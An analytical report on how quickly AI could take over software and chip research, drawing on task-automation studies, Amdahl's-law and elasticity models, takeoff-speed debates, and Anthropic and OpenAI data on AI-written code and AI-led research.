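A lag delays the benefits of automated work, but it need not slow the handover from people to AI. Suppose AI's share of a chip company's design work rises from 10% to 90% during January, and each design takes a year to become a working chip. AI-designed chips will then rise from 10% to 90% of the company's new chips during the following January. That is a year later, but the transition still takes a month.

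A mixture of lags would spread out the benefits. If half of the company's improvements reached customers after one year and the other half took three because they needed new factory equipment, a handover to AI in a single month would lead to two jumps in progress, two years apart. Anyone watching only the chips might mistake this for a gradual transition.

Lags do slow a handover when AI must improve before it can take on more work. Suppose today's AI can do a tenth of software research, and laboratories need four more generations of models, each trained for three months on the results of the last, before AI can do nine tenths. The handover then takes at least a year. In chip design, the more capable AI could come entirely from software research, so how soon it could replace designers would depend on the lag in software, however long the resulting chips took to print. In factories, AI can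 take over physical tasks only after somebody has built and installed the robots.

Lags can also affect which work companies automate first. Forethought expects anyone who wants rapid AI progress to automate software before chips, because the results arrive sooner. This is a good reason to expect an earlier transition in software, but it is little guide to how long the transition in chip technology would take once it began. That depends more on the kind of tasks chip designers and engineers do than on how long their products spend in a factory.

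## Why research work is handed over task by task

A researcher's job consists of many tasks, and AI may learn some of them years before others. Forethought sees this, along with time lags, as a reason to doubt that AI will take over any area suddenly. It expects a more gradual handover where tasks are more varied, data about them are scarcer, or the work is physical or slow. Partly because of these differences, it ranks software first for suddenness and chip production last. Each part of the argument is reasonable, but each has exceptions large enough to affect the ranking.

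### Variety, data and slow feedback

Work that involves many different tasks is slower to automate if AI has to learn each task separately. Building and running a chip factory takes welders, electricians, process engineers and maintenance crews, and a robot that can weld a pipe can't necessarily diagnose a faulty pump. Researchers at an AI laboratory mostly read, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, so a few skills cover much of what they do.

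The obvious objection is that developers no longer build a separate system for each job. One general model can write code, draft a contract and read a circuit diagram, and better reasoning helps with all of these. If most of the tasks AI can't yet do require the same general improvement, it could become able to do many very different ones at about the same time.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave language models about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. People with experience of the work then judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. Newer models improved on short and long tasks alike. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from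 roughly 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding.

These results partly support the objection, because AI improved at very different tasks at the same time. But it improved gradually. Success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which Mertens and colleagues consider rapid but which is not a sudden jump. At that pace, AI takes about nine months longer to reach the same success rate on a task ten times as long. If employers handed over work only once AI succeeded 95% of the time, they could therefore hand over tasks of very different lengths within a short period, after years in which AI was useful but unreliable. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Average success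 ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on installation, maintenance and repair, a gap of about two years' progress. A language model could attempt all the tasks in text, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly a robot could learn to repair the pump.

AI learns most easily from recorded examples. Programmers have put vast amounts of code online, and laboratories can ask their own experts to fill in the gaps. Forethought finds much less online material on chip technology, and for many physical tasks somebody would have to collect the data first.

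AI can sometimes manage with few examples by practising, provided that a computer can easily check its answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete about half of software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, even when they would take a person years or decades. Choosing a promising research direction is hard to check and needs new ideas, so the prediction doesn't cover it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the novel part of a task as the part that AI can't speed up, and cites coding tests on which AI does much worse as tasks become less familiar. A shortage of relevant data could therefore hold back the last part of software research too, despite all the code online.

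Slow tasks produce less data to learn from unless many attempts can be run in parallel or simulated. If a factory job takes a month, one robot can learn from only twelve attempts a year, but a thousand robots could make 12,000, and a simulation could provide millions. Parallel attempts help less when each one depends on the result of the last, and a simulation helps only if it reproduces the problems that occur in the real job.

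Feedback can be slow in AI research as well as in factories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI researchers have to work with ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model.

### From better AI to a larger share of the work

Tadepalli uses METR's measurements to estimate how fast AI's share of research tasks could rise. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none longer, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work is still too long for AI. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

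That implies a fast handover. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, as it has since 2023, the share of work left to people falls from a half to a tenth in about eight months. If tasks become rarer with length at the slowest rate in Tadepalli's range, the same drop takes about 19 months.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, describes a slower shift. In Kwa's model, AI's share of the work follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Moving from 50% to 90% takes 27 to 10,000 times as much effective compute, or 1.3 to 3.6 years at the model's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year. Kwa calls the assumptions "basically educated guesses".

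Tadepalli's estimate is shorter partly because it assumes a sharp cut-off at the horizon. AI's success rate falls steeply with task length on METR's software tasks, but gradually on the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied. If AI research resembles the office tasks, AI will do much of the work unreliably for a long time before and after the horizon reaches it. People will have to keep checking that work, and the handover will take longer than eight months.

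### Gradual automation with a sudden speed-up

Even a steady handover can produce a sudden acceleration. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, while the rest keeps its human pace. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days, so:

speed-up = 1/(1 − *f*)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. The table shows what happens if *f* rises evenly from zero to 100% over five years. In the last column, 20% of the original time went to experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI takes over the other 80% at the same steady rate.

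| Years since the start | AI's share of the work it can take over | Speed-up with no fixed experiments | Speed-up with 20% fixed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.25× | 1.2× |
| 2.5 | 50% | 2× | 1.7× |
| 4 | 80% | 5× | 2.8× |
| 4.5 | 90% | 10× | 3.6× |
| 5 | 100% | no limit | 5× |

Without fixed experiments, the first doubling of speed takes two and a half years, and the doubling from 5× to 10× takes six months. AI takes four years to go from doing 10% of tasks to doing 90%, but more than half of the speed-up comes in the last six months. With fixed experiments, the speed-up never exceeds 5×, however good AI becomes at everything else. The true share of such experiments depends heavily on compute, and estimates of that limit vary widely.

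Automating a small part of a project speeds up the whole project only slightly. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) calculates that if one stage takes 20% of the time in a chip design project, making that stage 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. Wang adds that when AI makes designs easy to generate, a company can even end up accepting fewer changes, because its engineers and test tools receive more designs than they can check.

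The formula also overestimates how easily a company can reorganise. In Kwa's version, people move to the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others. But a programmer may not be good at choosing research directions, and many people working on one problem will get in one another's way. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found similar trouble among AI agents. It tested teams of agents on work divided up in advance, and even on the tasks that were easiest to divide, the teams sped up much less than Amdahl's law allows.

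Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, equivalent to speeding up research labour by 1.33× to 2×. On the five-year curve, these figures fall in the first half of the transition, so a modest speed-up now is poor evidence that the rest of the speed-up will be modest.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because it predicts smaller speed-ups from AI before then. If AI helps less early on, full automation comes later, but more of the acceleration happens at the end.

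### Tasks that depend on one another

The formula assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another. Extra code is useless, for example, if nobody has time to interpret the results. Economists call such tasks complements, but they usually allow for some substitution between them. A laboratory with too few people to plan experiments might partly compensate by running more experiments.

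Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) applied this kind of model to the whole economy. In their model, rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag behind. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call these lagging tasks weak links.

Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to AI research and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of compute. Improving at a task it can already do also counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats higher quality as equivalent to more output.

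With unlimited AI labour, the most research that a staff of *L* people could produce is:

*L* × [1/(1 − *f*)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *f* is again the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. At σ = 0, extra output cannot make up for any of the shortage, and the formula gives the same speed-up as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. The table, calculated from Tadepalli's equations, gives research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce without AI.

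| Share of tasks AI can do | Unlimited AI, σ = 0 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.61 | AI labour equal to nine times the staff, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× | 4.2× |
| 80% | 5× | 62× | 9.2× |
| 90% | 10× | 366× | 10× |

When AI can do half of the tasks, going from nine AI workers per person to an unlimited number raises output only from 4.2× to 5.9×. The shortage of people limits output, so the laboratory needs AI that can do more kinds of work. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited AI workers would raise output to 366×. But with nine per person, the laboratory has only ten times as many workers as before, counting AI, so output cannot exceed 10×. Further capability would add nothing until AI became cheaper to run.

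Tadepalli shows that, with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, acceleration can last only if AI both becomes more efficient and takes over more tasks. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour must more than double, and so must the ceiling set by tasks that only humans can do. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labour and 3.45 for the ceiling. In 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the assumptions, both figures exceed one. In another 37%, AI takes over tasks fast enough but does not become efficient enough. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because the data are too weak to support one.

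In 37% of the simulations, AI takes over research tasks quickly, but progress does not keep accelerating. These simulations are at least as relevant as the others to how sudden the shift could be. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and it never has AI automate quite all research. It treats an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient worker, so it may underestimate what happens near the end of the transition.

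### The argument over a sudden jump

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI systems that are fairly good at improving AI will come before one that is very good at it. Competing developers will use the weaker systems as soon as they help, so progress should speed up noticeably before any system can do the whole job. The world could go straight from ordinary to runaway progress only if everyone missed the useful systems in between.

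This is a good argument against a jump from nothing but a weaker one for a long transition, because a curve can be continuous and still very steep. On the five-year curve above, each self-improver follows a slightly weaker one, yet speed still doubles between year 4 and year 4.5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI progress to have important thresholds. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are about three times as large, but only humans developed science and industry. A fairly small gain in an AI's general ability might likewise open up a huge range of tasks. Yudkowsky also compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average and grows if it triggers slightly more than one.

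Economic models of AI research contain a threshold like this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, and they see signs that the figure is rising. Crossing 15% would not in itself cause a jump, because a feedback loop just above the threshold at first behaves almost like one just below it, and the difference becomes large only after many cycles.

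The comparison with brains is therefore the better argument for suddenness. If AI lacked only one general skill needed for AI research, such as good judgement about which ideas to try, acquiring it could remove the last human bottleneck in a single step. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether such skills develop gradually. Mertens and colleagues found gradual improvement almost everywhere they looked, which supports Christiano's view that they do. But they tested models from 2025 or earlier on ordinary office tasks, and research judgement could develop differently.

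Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for describing AI as a "normal technology", emphasise limits outside the AI system. Turning a new method into a dependable product takes longer than inventing it, and changing how organisations work takes longer still. People have to learn from real use, often under safety rules that exist for good reasons. A more intelligent system does not automatically speed up any of this.

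*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar case about AI research. When AI does 95% of a process, the other 5% can still limit its speed, whether that is creative judgement or bureaucracy. AI might avoid the slow part by inventing a different process, as Indian drug companies did in the 1990s when they found much cheaper ways to make medicines. Even so, the Indian industry needed years of trials, regulatory work and adaptation.

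Even if this objection holds and 5% of the work keeps its human pace, Amdahl's law still allows a speed-up of up to 20×. Acceleration would not be unlimited, but it would still feel fast. These limits also affect factories more than laboratories, because a factory has to train people to work around new machinery and prove that it is safe.

Forecasters seem to take such bottlenecks seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, would happen in two. Even for scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate was only 18%.

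### Davidson's estimate from 2023

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson estimated the length of the transition as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. The estimate therefore concerns what AI could do, not how widely people use it.

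Davidson guessed that the step would require 10,000 times as much effective compute in training, with anything from ten to 100 million times seeming plausible. In his best-guess scenario, crossing that gap took about 12 years with human effort alone and about five once AI helped with research. He then ran the model many times with different assumptions:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Whole economy | Software and hardware research |
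|---|---|---|
| Median of the model | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Davidson's own median | 3 years | 5 years |
| Davidson's 10th to 90th percentile | 0.3 to 20 years | 1 to 25 years |

Davidson thought research might be much easier to automate than the wider economy, so it would reach 20% automation earlier, when AI could give less help. This is why research takes longer than the whole economy from that point on. By the time the wider economy reached 20%, AI might already be doing most AI research and driving much faster progress.

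Some of the growth rates in Davidson's model now look too low. A simple version of the calculation assumed that effective compute grew about threefold a year, so closing the 10,000-fold gap would take eight years without any help from AI. At the yearly growth of 12.5-fold to 50-fold discussed at the start of this report, closing it would take between 2.4 and 3.6 years. But the size of the gap is still a guess, and the model ignores delays in putting AI to work.

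Davidson's later work is mostly about what happens once AI research is fully automated. In his 2025 papers with Daniel Eth and with Thomas Houlden, he examines whether progress would then accelerate. In a 2026 paper with Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, he returns to partial automation and, according to Tadepalli, examines how much the speed of automation matters. The 2023 figures also combine the two kinds of research, so they cannot show whether AI would take over software or hardware research faster.

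## How far AI has taken over software research

AI has taken over more of coding than of any other part of AI research. According to Anthropic, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, so almost all of the increase happened within 15 months.

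Claude's share of the code may be higher than 80%. That figure covers only code that went into production, and Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The company's tracking also misses some of what Claude wrote, and ordinary programs generate some of the remaining code, so people may write far less than 20%.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could both suggest and run code, and climbed faster in 2026, when newer models could work alone for longer.

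These figures don't show whether people write less code than before. If output per engineer is eight times as high and people write 20% of it, each engineer writes 1.6 times as much as in 2024. At that level of output, engineers write less than in 2024 only if Claude's share exceeds 87.5%. Some staff have clearly stopped writing code, including one who had written none for about five months. But much of the rise in Claude's share could come from extra code that nobody would have written by hand. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

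### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that covers its AI research and development as a whole. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
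- **AL5, fully autonomous:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution without anyone's involvement.

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Accounts differ on when the rise began. Mint gives a share of less than 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. Both could be right if the share reached 1% between the two months. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts it at "effectively nothing" at the start of the year. The index goes back to August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude therefore seems to have led almost none of the research for at least six months, and then to have reached a quarter of it within the next five or six months.

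According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

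Anthropic is thus using its own product to rate that product, and no outsider has published a check of the ratings. The sample also dates from July 2026, when staff had already reorganised their work around AI, so it probably includes tasks that exist only because AI made them easy.

A cut-off between levels can also make gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose Claude does 70% of the work on each of 100 tasks in February and 80% in August, and counts as leading a task if it does at least 75% of the work. Claude would go from leading none of the tasks to leading all of them, although its share of the work on each grew by only ten percentage points. The actual rise at Anthropic was less extreme, but some of it may have the same cause, since so much of the work is now one level below the cut-off.

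### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), the company defines such an assistant as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

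A system can meet this definition while people still choose the tasks and help with them. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Use of agents grew across the phases between January and August 2026, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning.

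In June, agents were still doing less work in total than OpenAI's human researchers. By the September announcement, they were doing 3.1 hours of work for every hour of human labour, or 76% of all hours worked. But an hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's. If a researcher starts four agents on the same problem and keeps only the best answer, agents account for most of the hours, but three quarters of their work is discarded.

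*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 21 November that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This figure and the September one do not show a trend, because the tasks are shorter and the September figure covers only tasks that succeeded. Results also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A laboratory can therefore have AI write most of its code and still rely on people for some of the hardest programming.

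### From running experiments to choosing them

AI is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

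In a more open-ended test, two people and a group of Claude agents separately studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on how much it closed the gap between the results of the weak supervisor alone and those of the strong model trained on correct answers. The people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents designed all their experiments themselves, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. If the two people worked ordinary 40-hour weeks, the agents used ten times as many hours. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

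Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026.

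Claude had an advantage in this test because the researcher's choice was known to be poor. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half of the researcher's choices were good and half were poor, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 42% of the time. That is close enough to half for the suggestions to be useful to a researcher who is stuck, but it doesn't justify letting Claude make all the decisions.

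Findings from outside the laboratories are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si and co-authors in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra that found weaknesses in taste and execution. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

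### How much faster people work

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded the extra work that AI makes possible. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording.

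In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to doubt surveys. METR makes this point about Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment that covers models up to Opus 4.6. METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

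When METR repeated its experiment later in 2025, some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in early 2026 (Cunningham et al.), well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's researchers may benefit more because they have better models and more compute, or they may be more optimistic.

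In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. That is consistent with even a fourfold gain in productivity, because under Redwood Research's conversion, described earlier, research staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

### Why the pace lags behind AI's share of the work

AI can write all the code for a research project without doubling the project's pace, as this imaginary example shows. The project takes 20 working days, eight of them for coding. In the middle column, AI does the coding in half a day, but people need an extra day to review the result. In the last column, AI also does most of the work of choosing and interpreting experiments.

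| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI coding | Days with AI coding and judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experiment | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Writing the code | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviewing the code | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting for the experiment to run | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Interpreting the results | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **20** | **13.5** | **10.5** |
| **Speed-up** | | **1.5×** | **1.9×** |

Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can check it. Suppose an engineer used to review ten changes a week, each taking an hour. Reviewing eight times as many would take 80 hours. If the engineer has only 30 hours a week for review, they can review 30 changes, so output rises threefold instead of eightfold.

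AI can also review code, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website. That is impressive because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but a laboratory that dropped human review would have to accept the risk from bugs like the other two thirds.

**Choosing problems** takes up more of people's time as other work takes less effort. Anthropic reports a surge in new ideas, tools and projects, far more than it can pursue. Someone has to decide which of them matter, because faster execution doesn't help if the laboratory is working on the wrong problem.

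**Experiments** need compute as well as labour. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Agents can write more experiments in an afternoon than a laboratory has chips to run, so some have to wait. Running the agents also takes chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but further growth at anything like that rate would soon take chips away from experiments.

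The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI says this coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and a larger supply of compute. AI may have made researchers more productive, or they may have run more experiments because they had more compute.

**Extra work** raises AI's share without replacing anything people did before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring Anthropic's next model forward by four years, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

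A reader of Redwood Research's blog argued that the volume of code exaggerates AI's contribution, even when all of the code is useful. If AI were worth exactly as much as making every engineer work several times as fast, the faster engineers would still write less code than engineers with AI do. Writing code by hand would still be slow relative to their other work, so they would spend more of their time on that other work.

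Anthropic reasonably replies that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. It says AI is already good at this work. If people only need to set the direction, each of them can steer far more research than before, even if AI never develops good judgement. The argument is persuasive about human effort, but reducing that effort would do little to shorten the wait for chips.

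### Where software research stands on the elasticity scale

No laboratory has published a direct measurement of where it stands on the transition's 10%-to-90% scale, but OpenAI's spending allows a rough estimate. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

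The average must therefore be at least $940 a day: a tenth of the researchers using $7,000 or more contribute $700 to it, and the next four tenths, at $600 or more, contribute $240. Suppose a researcher costs $4,000 per working day, or about $1 million a year. AI would then make up at least 19% of combined spending on people and AI. The result depends on pay:

| Assumed cost of a researcher per day | AI's minimum share of combined spending |
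|---|---|
| $2,000 | 32% |
| $4,000 | 19% |
| $8,000 | 11% |

On this estimate, OpenAI's research had entered the transition by August 2026 but was probably still early in it. The heaviest users were much further along. Udinmwen reports that top researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. For a researcher who costs $4,000 a day, that would be 85% of the combined spending on the researcher and AI.

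Using spending in place of elasticity may overstate AI's role. A company that makes its own models may encourage staff to use them freely to find out what they can do, and it pays less than customers do. If AI cost OpenAI half as much as it charges, the 19% would fall to 11%. But the minimum leaves out everything above the two thresholds, so the true average could be several times higher.

Anthropic's 26% seems similar, but treating it as Claude's share of the work would introduce two errors. It would overstate Claude's share because a person still sets the task and supervises at AL4. It would also leave out what Claude contributes at AL3, where most of the remaining work is, and this omission may not offset the overstatement.

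Better data would settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, and separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers. They also suggest that a laboratory randomly vary the labour and compute its teams receive, then compare the results. Since that would be expensive, a laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead. Even then, it would be hard to measure the effect on overall progress without good estimates of software efficiency. Those estimates have become less certain because developers have disclosed little about the compute used for models released since 2024.

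### Has the handover been sudden?

The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Company | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by AI | Anthropic | Low single digits to over 80% | February 2025 to May 2026 |
| Research led by AI | Anthropic | About 1% to 26% | February or March to August 2026 |
| Agents' working days per human working day | OpenAI | Below 1 to 3.1 | June to early September 2026 |
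| Pace of progress due to AI | Anthropic | No sustained doubling | Up to September 2026 |

Coding shifted suddenly from engineers to AI. It had filled much of an engineer's day, and AI took over most of it in little more than a year, after four years with no comparable change. Research as a whole had only begun to shift by August 2026, though it was changing fast.

If the share of research that Claude leads kept rising in a straight line, it would take 16 to 19 months to go from 10% to 90%, depending on whether the rise began in March or February. If it followed an S-curve, it would take six or seven months. Both are near the short end of Forethought's range, which runs from months to decades. But both projections rest on two data points from one company's index, and they assume that setting research directions will be no harder to hand over than the work Claude leads now. The OpenAI data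 suggest that it will be harder, since agents rarely do high-level planning there.

Companies could also deliberately slow the handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development, and IT之家 notes that the company's figures would probably change if that happened.

The evidence of a sudden change comes almost entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google told METR that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though how much varies by task. Google's statement could be true of a laboratory at almost any point in the transition.

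## How much faster software progress could become

Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers an AI workforce could equal by counting tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces. The chips OpenAI has for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about a working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

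An expert's day of work might take ten times as many tokens, or a tenth as many, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers. The calculation also assumes that AI with an expert's skill would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of its capacity to serve customers. If only a tenth of the capacity went to research, the central estimate would fall to 2 million, still hundreds of times the number of researchers at a leading company.

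Better software would enlarge this workforce without any new chips. The price of running a model at a given capability level has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, because of both better software and cheaper hardware. If improvement continues at current rates, Chan and colleagues expect an automated workforce to grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

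### Why progress would rise by much less

Duplicated work and a fixed supply of compute, both described earlier, would keep progress from rising as much as the workforce. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts rough numbers on these losses:

speed-up = (increase in number of researchers)^0.3 × (increase in thinking speed)^0.5

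The exponent for thinking speed is 0.5 because the formula gives labour and compute equal weight, and compute stays fixed. The exponent for the number of researchers is lower because it also accounts for duplicated work. Forethought imagines AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but the formula gives a speed-up of only about 15×, from 2.8× for the extra researchers multiplied by 5.5× for faster thinking.

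Under the same formula, the enormous range in Chan and colleagues' estimate leads to a much narrower range of speed-ups. Suppose a company replaces 5,000 researchers with AI that thinks at human speed. Software progress would become 6 times as fast with 2 million AI researchers, 12 times as fast with 20 million and 24 times as fast with 200 million. Thinking speed also makes a large difference. The tokens needed for 20 million AI researchers at human speed would be enough for about 670,000 at 30 times human speed, which would make progress 24 times as fast instead of 12.

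### Estimates of the initial speed-up

Forethought's earlier note on suddenness gives a range of 2× to 20× for the initial speed-up in software and calls the estimates behind it very speculative. The later model uses 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×, relative to the pace of 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden compared several methods:

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five researchers for the total effect | 10× |
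| Asking for the effect of each source of improvement separately | 28× |
| Asking researchers how much a shortage of compute would slow them down | 21× |
| The formula above | 15× |
| AI 2027's list of specific gains, such as smaller and better-chosen experiments | 5× for a superhuman coder, 417× for a superhuman AI researcher |

These figures are all estimates, not measurements. In the first row, the five researchers' answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2× to 20×, with an average of 5×. Forethought doubled that average because it attributes half of all progress to software. In the third row, researchers thought a tenth of the compute would make them 40% slower, but the formula implies 68%. Either the researchers underestimate how much they depend on experiments, or the formula gives compute too much weight.

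The two figures from AI 2027 differ so much because they describe different kinds of AI. A superhuman coder matches the best people at programming but lags behind them in research judgement, while a superhuman researcher matches them at both. Even for the superhuman researcher, AI 2027's forecast uses a multiplier of 25 rather than 417.

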